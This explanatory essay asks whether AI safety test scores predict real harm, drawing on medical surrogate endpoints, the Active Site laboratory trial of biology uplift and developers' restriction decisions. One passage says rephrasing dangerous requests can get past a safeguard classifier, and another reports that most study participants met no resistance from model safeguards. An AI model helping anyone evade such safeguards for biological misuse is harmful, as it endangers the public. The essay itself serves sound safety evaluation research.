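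Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers use two chatbots. Chatbot A scores 90 on a persuasion test and plays a part in 40 frauds a year, while chatbot B scores 60 and plays a part in 10. A regulator withdraws A, most of the scammers who used it move to B, and B then plays a part in 45 frauds a year. The test ranked the chatbots correctly, but withdrawing A only reduced the yearly total from 50 frauds to 45.

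Restricting AI systems can reduce harm even when the indicator used to select them doesn't predict harm. A regulator that withdrew half of all chatbots by drawing lots would probably prevent some fraud. To show that the indicator predicts harm, we would have to compare restricting high-scoring systems with restricting the same number of systems chosen at random.

In a well-known medical case, an indicator correctly ranked patients by risk but still misled doctors about treatment. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly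 assigned each one to a drug or a placebo.

They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the treated patients had died. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final figures for an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

About one extra patient died for every 21 treated with the drugs. Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

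In CAST, the extra heartbeats went away, so the patients seemed safer when they were in more danger. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that adds a safeguard, sees a better score on a misuse test, and releases a model that then does harm. This is a false negative, the opposite error to a needless restriction. CAST is therefore a strong reason not to trust an unvalidated indicator, but critics of AI restrictions cannot use it as direct evidence that most restrictions are needless.

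### Prentice's criteria

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an indicator that stands in for the true outcome of a trial. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a "rather restrictive criterion" for using the term, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

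Researchers usually check this using four conditions. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, states them in plain words. In the table, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome, and f is a probability distribution. In the AI example, Z is whether a model has a safeguard classifier, S is the share of dangerous test requests it answers, and T is the harm its users do.

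| Condition | In symbols | In the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | The classifier reduces harm |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | The classifier reduces dangerous answers in the test |
| The surrogate and the true outcome are related | f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | Models that give fewer dangerous answers in the test do less harm |
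| Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome | f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | Models with the same test result do equal harm, with or without a classifier |

Prentice worked with the time until a patient dies or falls ill. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give his version of the last condition as

λ_T(t; S(t), Z) ≡ λ_T(t; S(t))

where λ_T is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome at time t. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate.

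Extra beats failed this condition in CAST. If the risk of death had depended only on the number of extra beats, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients on placebo. The AI example could easily fail it too. Suppose two models each answer 5% of the dangerous test requests, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because a classifier recognises the wording of the requests. Rephrasing a request can get an attacker past the classifier but does not give the first model the knowledge it lacks, so the second model is more dangerous despite having the same test result.

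Few surrogates meet the last condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The criteria also can't replace data on the true outcome, T, because nobody can check the conditions that involve T without measuring it.

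Later methods estimate how good a surrogate is instead of giving a yes or no. Weir and Taylor describe one that pools many trials and calculates two values of R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The individual-level value measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients. The trial-level value measures whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. The two values correspond roughly to the questions about ranking and about reducing harm, respectively. Under guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which Weir and Taylor quote, an association among patients is not sufficient on its own.

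With enough trials, statisticians can also calculate the smallest change in the surrogate that would justify predicting a change in the outcome. Such a figure would be very useful to an AI regulator, because it would show developers how far a misuse score has to fall before harm can be expected to fall. To calculate it, researchers would need many safeguards or restrictions, each with a comparison group and a count of harms. But developers usually introduce a safeguard for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

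Under its accelerated approval programme, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious condition because of its effect on a surrogate that hasn't been validated but is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run trials to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw the drug if the trials fail. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of such conditional approvals, with later trials on outcomes that matter to patients.

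Accelerated drug approval is a good precedent for acting on an unvalidated indicator, provided that the action is provisional and somebody has a duty to collect the missing evidence. But accelerated approval uses the indicator to give patients access to a drug, and the patients who take it supply that evidence. Restricting an AI system reduces the use that would supply it.

### Why restriction hides the outcome

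A developer might test 100 models, withhold the 20 with the highest danger scores and release the other 80. If two of the released models cause harm, the developer learns that its test missed two dangerous models and that the harm rate among low-scoring models is about 2.5%. It learns nothing about the rate among the 20 models it withheld. That rate could be 2.5%, which would make the test useless for ranking, or 50%, which would make the test very good.

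If no harm follows a restriction, as with GPT-2, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary, and waiting longer doesn't show which. Doctors have the same problem with a single patient, because they can see what happens with a drug or without it, but not both. Trials get around this by comparing a large group that gets the drug with one that doesn't, but a developer with one frontier model has no second group.

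Milder restrictions leave more evidence of whether an indicator predicts harm. A developer that gives a model to vetted users can see how they use it, although these are the people least likely to misuse it. For minor harms, a developer could run an experiment in which it lets through a random 1% of the requests that its classifier flags as spam and counts how many lead to spam. It would be irresponsible to do this with requests about pathogens.

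Sometimes an outside event lifts a restriction for reasons unrelated to danger. This happened in New York in 1966, after the US Supreme Court decided *Baxstrom v. Herold*. The state had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence ended. The court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because other people facing commitment to a mental hospital could have a jury review their cases. New York had considered nearly 1,000 patients in a similar position too dangerous to go home or to an ordinary mental hospital. After the ruling, it transferred them from its secure hospitals to ordinary ones, and many later went home.

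The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four years. About 20% assaulted someone, in hospital or outside, and about 3% were dangerous enough for the state to return them to a secure hospital. Steadman and Gary Keveles also followed 121 patients who had returned to the community, for an average of two and a half years. Courts convicted nine of them, only one for a violent crime.

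The number of false positives depends on how we define "dangerous". If it means likely to assault anyone, the state was wrong about roughly 80% of the patients, and if it means needing a secure hospital, roughly 97%. Under both definitions the state greatly overestimated the danger, and it could not have found this out while it kept the patients locked up.

The Baxstrom figures have limits as well. Many of the patients had grown old in confinement, so they may have been more dangerous when the state first committed them. Most went to other hospitals, where staff still supervised them. Hospitals chose which patients to discharge, and presumably chose the safer ones, so the very low rate among the 121 does not apply to all the patients. The figures show that the judgement of danger was usually wrong, but without a comparison with similar people whom psychiatrists had judged safe, they cannot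 show whether it was better than chance at picking out the more violent patients.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be a leak, a court order or a rival's release that puts a restricted ability into general use. Researchers could then count the resulting harms. They would learn most if they had written down the indicator's prediction beforehand, because otherwise people on both sides could reinterpret it. A leak is still a poor experiment because it usually involves only one model. It is also irreversible, since no one can recall downloaded weights, whereas the state could return a violent patient to a secure hospital.

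### The limit set by rare harms

Even without restrictions, rare harms would be hard to use for validation. Suppose that each of n independent systems has the same probability p of causing the harm. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

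The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. After 30 harmless releases, p could still be as high as 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 harmless releases, and lowering it to one in 1,000 would take 3,000.

There will not be that many frontier models for a long time. In the forecast quoted earlier, 165 models exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If all of them proved harmless, the upper bound on the probability of harm would be about 1.8% per model, which would be low enough to be reassuring about spam but not about a pandemic.

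The bound is often too optimistic, because AI systems are rarely independent. Thirty models adapted from the same base model share its weaknesses, and in the extreme case they count as one observation. Some harms also take years to prepare, so a model released last month provides little evidence so far.

People who think that AI systems are safe can't get much from a clean record, but neither can people who think that they are dangerous. A bound of 10% does not mean that the probability is near 10%. It could be zero. And if 30 high-scoring and 30 low-scoring systems have all been harmless, the bound is 10% for both groups, so the record can't show whether the score means anything. (How many false alarms a rare harm produces is a further matter, for the section on their cost.)

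Common harms such as fraud and harassment can happen many times with a single model, because a popular chatbot has millions of users. If developers shared the data, researchers could compare indicators with outcomes for fraud long before they could for biological attacks. An indicator validated for fraud would still not be validated for weapons, because the actors and obstacles are different. For the rarest and worst harms, the only practical option is to test the steps leading to harm that people can observe safely.

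### Testing safe tasks against similar tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to do this by measuring uplift. Some participants in an experiment work with ordinary tools such as search engines, others work with the AI system as well, and the system also attempts the task by itself. The main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

If people complete two of ten steps without AI and six with it, U is 3. If they can do nothing without AI and something with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny. U is also 3 when success rises from 1% to 3%, so the ratio needs careful interpretation.

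In experiments such as the biology laboratory trial in the next section, participants work on a safe task in place of a dangerous one, so researchers must show that uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as its complexity, the expertise it needs and how easily others could detect it, then calculating how similar any two tasks are. Researchers would first test whether performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extend the findings to less similar ones.

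The framework's suggested standard is an R² above 0.25, or a correlation above 0.5, on tasks that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. This is a low standard for a decision about release, because the typical error would still be about 87% as large as if we ignored the safe task and guessed the average every time. The appendix recommends an even lower standard, a minimum *correlation* of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06 and would leave the typical error about 97% as large. The first standard requires a safe task to explain four times as much of the variation as the second, so anyone who adopts the framework will have to choose between them.

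The method in the appendix also requires measuring uplift on both the safe task and the target task. Researchers can do this when the target is a harmless laboratory procedure or a written plan, but not when it is making a pathogen. They still have to assume that the most dangerous task they can test is similar enough to the real one for the results to apply.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with a safe task of designing a protocol for a harmless protein and a target task of planning how to acquire materials with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They assign the pair a similarity of 0.78 and calculate an 88% chance that the safe task would be a valid stand-in:

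1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)) ≈ 0.88

They say they assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration. These values are generous, since the formula gives a 68% chance of validity even when the similarity is zero. Most of the 88% therefore does not depend on how similar the tasks are, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding about biology tests.

Researchers could eventually use the framework to learn which safe tasks predict performance on other tasks they can test, which would be an advance over choosing tasks by intuition. They could not use it to determine how many people would attempt an attack, or whether a restriction would stop them.

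Human experiments are also slow, and a new model may come out before the results do. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past experiments to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from models whose uplift they have already measured. Developers could then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. This method would give benchmarks the validation against uplift that they now lack, but it needs far more data than researchers have. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, and data are available for only one.

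### What safety benchmarks leave out

Few safety benchmarks come with even the earlier parts of this evidence. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly on pass or failure rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Just 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

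Yu and colleagues describe the typical benchmark as a proxy of a proxy. Designers reduce an idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts, then reduce a model's answers to a number. Usually nobody has compared that number with events outside the test. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because the scale has no known relation to what happens to them.

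One proposed method combines a benchmark's failure rate with how often the relevant requests occur in real use. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous prompts. If one in 1,000 requests to the first model is dangerous, and one in 10,000 to the second, the models will give 20 and 2 harmful answers per million requests. Yu and colleagues similarly find that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk implied by their use. A developer with usage data can do this calculation easily, and it improves on the benchmark score alone. But it estimates only the number of harmful answers, and estimating the damage requires further assumptions about what users do with them.

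The review is good evidence that most safety benchmarks are unvalidated, but it does not show that they fail to predict harm. Yu and colleagues examined how researchers built and reported the benchmarks and did not compare scores with outcomes.

### Asking experts to supply the missing link

If nobody can observe how a score relates to harm, experts can estimate the relationship. The research organisation SaferAI tried this for cyberattacks in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a scenario in which criminals send targeted phishing messages to a large American company, install malware, and steal data or money. They divided the scenario into six steps and studied the probability that the criminals succeed at one of them, creating and deploying the malware.

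They linked this step to Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

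The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts took part to the end, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

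The disagreement among the experts is more informative than the average. They worked in two groups, and for the fourth puzzle the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware work is messier than the puzzles, so solving them is weak evidence about attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the puzzles measure, and they recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

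SaferAI's later *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to every uncertain quantity in a risk model. It also removes some of the ambiguity in the pilot, where participants had asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. It defines "can solve" as solving the task more than nine times out of ten, along with easier tasks, while mostly failing at harder ones. The paper cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for using expert estimates where direct data are missing.

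Estimates of this kind make a developer's reasoning explicit. A company would have to say that a model with a given score raises the chance of a successful attack from 25% to, say, 45%, rather than just call the score "concerning", and others could dispute the figure. But asking more experts would only show more precisely what experts believe. To find out whether they are right, researchers would need to know how often criminal groups fail to produce working malware, with and without such a model. This is hard to learn because victims and police mostly hear about the attempts that succeed.

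## Biology test scores and what laboratory trials found

Failed attempts at biological weapons are as hard to count as failed cyberattacks, but biology researchers have tested more of the steps toward a weapon. They have compared models with virologists on written questions, had beginners answer the same questions with and without chatbots, graded plans, and watched 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The tests closest to real harm take the longest, and developers added safeguards to two well-known models before the laboratory results came out.

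### Questions about laboratory work

Many biology tests for AI involve finding what went wrong in an experiment. To make ProtocolQA, which METR suggests in its template as a first check, the designers changed or removed steps in published laboratory procedures. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model has to work out from the results which step needs correcting and pick its answer from a list. OpenAI uses a harder version with 108 questions, in which the model writes the answer itself.

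Human scores differ greatly between the two versions. Experts get 79% on the multiple-choice version, according to METR's template. OpenAI gave its own version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, OpenAI reported that all the models it compared scored below both figures. But on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, all the models beat the human average of 40%. A developer can therefore truthfully describe such a model as better or worse than people at fixing failed experiments, depending on which test it quotes.

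SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety also developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), now the best-known indicator in this field. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments. The model must usually pick all the true statements from a list of four to ten. Guessing rarely works because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024.

Virologists also score low on the test, averaging 22.2% according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.1% for the 107 questions that need no images. These scores don't measure how often virologists solve problems in their own laboratories, where they can ask a colleague, look at the sample again and repeat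 the experiment.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. METR (2026) explains that companies deciding whether to release a model could use low scores on biology tests to help rule out danger, but could no longer do so once models outperformed experts on most of the tests.

Matching experts' scores also no longer distinguishes the most capable models from the rest. Code World Model, which was built for programming research, scored about as well as the experts on the VCT and on a related test about human pathogens, but no better than other open models. If an expert-level score were enough to make a model dangerous, anyone could already download a dangerous model. The *Beam* report describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

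### Beginners with a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people without biology experience could use the information the models can provide. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions for two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several AI models. Another 47 participants, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

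On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which put them slightly above the experts. On the test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with AI, compared with 31% for experts. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for beginners with AI.

Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The improvement is large by either measure, but ten people answered most of the questions, and they knew when they had access to AI.

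A model's own score poorly predicted how well beginners did when using it, even on the same questions. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of beginners using AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, beginners with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The second result may be misleading because some participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data early.

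AI did not help on one long virology task. Participants with the internet alone scored 58.2%, and those with AI scored 53.4%. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, so participants did not have to find it. This suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from help finding the right information, which matters less to someone who already knows where to look.

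About 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers should either show that their models don't make dangerous biology much easier or add substantially stronger protections. But they had tested people only on computer tasks, and they called the effect on work in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

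### Plans, and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Writing a plan is closer to misuse than answering questions is, because people have to find the relevant information themselves and put it in a workable order. In a trial before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that the plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written with only the internet.

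Like any uplift ratio, this one does not show how good the plans were. Even a high-scoring plan can contain a mistake that makes it fail, and nobody can test the plans. Such trials have also tended to be very small. Zhang and colleagues cite examples of earlier uplift studies with 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic ran several other biology tests on Opus 4, including virology tasks and expert red-teaming. It then released the model under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards that make the deployed model harder to use for catastrophic harm and security measures that make its weights harder to steal.

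Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them anyway because the company could not rule out the need for them. Anthropic later described the decision as precautionary. As test results improved, the company could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education develop such weapons.

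Anthropic therefore restricted Opus 4 out of uncertainty, without claiming to have shown that the model was dangerous. People could still use the model, and the new safeguards targeted only certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under the lower standard. If the concern about Opus 4 was mistaken, users mainly lost answers to some biology questions, a much smaller loss than if Anthropic had withheld the model.

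### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run programs and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, a rating reserved for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and had chosen to be cautious. It released the agent with the additional safeguards that the rating requires.

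The scores could have been too low or too high. OpenAI tested versions it had trained not to refuse, but still regarded the results as a minimum. But an agent with a web browser can sometimes find test answers online, so its score may overstate its ability to solve new problems. The gpt-oss results, which OpenAI published the following month, were similarly hard to interpret.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and can't definitively predict real-world misuse. It considered the stakes high enough to prepare anyway. It later gave the reasoning model of GPT-5, its main model, the same High treatment it had first given one agent as a precaution.

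### The laboratory trial

While OpenAI was deciding about ChatGPT agent, a nonprofit called Active Site was already testing the underlying assumption in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier studies had mostly tested written plans and information searches, and the few in physical laboratories were short or had ten participants or fewer.

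Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants took a four-hour course on using chatbots, and the researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

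The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, spread over eight weeks. There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid
- growing human cells
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring RNA

Together, the tasks imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no procedures, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

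The researchers' main measure, announced in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
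| A typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The internet group did slightly better on the main measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells. This difference was just short of significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and significant among those with good attendance (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

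The AI group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got through was larger in the AI group. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. This could matter outside the trial, where a person who had got further after eight weeks could keep working and might finish.

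The participants' records suggest why not more of them finished. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups got the materials right about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

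### Interpreting the 5.2% and the 6.6%

The main result depends on the nine people who finished. If three more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, more than a third higher than the internet group's 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the rates they actually found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, so the result is poor evidence that AI gave no uplift.

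The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers decided on this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the original one, so it deserves less confidence than a planned analysis would. It still makes a very large average effect, such as a tenfold uplift, unlikely.

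The trial doesn't validate the test scores as predictors either, because it only compared AI with no AI. Active Site chose the models partly because they did well on ProtocolQA and the VCT, and everyone in the AI group could switch between them. Nobody worked with a deliberately weaker model. To find out whether scores predict uplift, researchers would need to compare models with different scores, in one large trial or in several over the years.

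That one result is still informative because many people had taken expert-level scores as a sign that AI would make beginners much more capable in a laboratory, and the trial found at most a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues found that using many of the same models more than tripled people's accuracy on written tasks. The two studies had different participants, tasks and measures, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But the contrast supports Hong and colleagues' conclusion that strong performance on written tests may overestimate the effect on physical laboratory work.

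The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and most of their materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, so the success rates may be too high. But participants could work only during study hours, and many were slow to learn how to use the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. A determined person with months to practise might get more from the same models. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice may not have helped much.

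The age of the models also limits the result. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and their warning applies even more to models released since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

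In a post by a co-author of the Active Site trial, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for LAB-Bench, the collection of tests that includes ProtocolQA. Finding people who could run the trial was a bigger obstacle than the cost. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

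Under this proposal, companies would sometimes release a model before the trial that could show it is dangerous. METR considers this acceptable when the company can tighten safeguards later and the chance of misuse in the meantime is low. It would not apply this reasoning to an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Vetted access to GPT-Rosalind

Two months after Hong and colleagues published their results, OpenAI restricted a biology model much more tightly than it had restricted ChatGPT agent. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 16 April 2026) announced a model for drug discovery and other biological research. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff. In September OpenAI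 opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

The scores in the announcement mostly measure how useful GPT-Rosalind is. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2. In a test with unpublished genetic data from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of its ten attempts ranked above 95% of human experts at prediction and around the 84th percentile at designing sequences. Taking the best of ten makes the model look better than a single attempt would, although a scientist who can check the answers might use it this way too.

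The largest improvement on LABBench2 was in designing the DNA and other materials for molecular cloning, the kind of work in which models had misled Active Site's participants. This is a reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds, since one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed may have become smaller. Beginners might still fail, because they would still have to do the laboratory work by hand.

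OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June for a later version, covers risk in more detail. OpenAI rated that version High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. It had also treated GPT-5.5, the general model from which it built GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High. The specialised model matched or beat the general one on five of the six risk tests and scored lower on the sixth, virology troubleshooting.

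Test scores alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely but limited GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to approved customers. A more important difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, though it should still refuse malicious requests. OpenAI also chose not to use automatic blocking for the specialised model, and relies mainly on checking who gets access. This makes sense if the aim is to let scientists work without constant refusals. But the restriction depends at least as much on what the model will do, and for whom, as on the capabilities the tests measure.

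OpenAI acknowledges that its thresholds are also partly guesses. For one test of protein design, it proposes to treat a score of 50% as the level of concern. It reasons that errors accumulate over a project with many steps, so a model probably becomes much more useful once its success rate at each step is fairly high. With five independent steps and one attempt at each, a 50% success rate gives only a 3% chance of completing the project, and a 90% rate gives 59%. The threshold might therefore belong well above 50% if each step can be tried only once. Someone who can repeat each step until it works could finish with a much lower success rate, so the right threshold depends on how much each attempt costs, which a test score does not include.

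Outsiders can't easily check these ratings because OpenAI and its partners wrote several of the tests and have kept the questions private. Keeping them private does make the scores more trustworthy, since it stops models from learning the answers during training. OpenAI says it will monitor how customers use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and may change the safeguards, but monitoring vetted customers will probably reveal little about misuse.

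### From a test result to an epidemic

Experts have also tried to estimate how much a test result should change estimates of the risk of an epidemic. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with good records to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

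The median expert put the annual risk of at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. If the estimate were right, it would justify quite burdensome precautions.

The same institute later checked some experts' judgement against the results of the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the results came out, each predicted how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

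| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could also be partly due to chance. All three groups expected AI to help, and the median respondent expected it to more than double the success rate.

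After seeing the results, respondents changed their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage, and both surveys covered accidents as well as attacks.) A small change is reasonable, since the trial involved only beginners, and an epidemic could also start with an expert or a laboratory accident.

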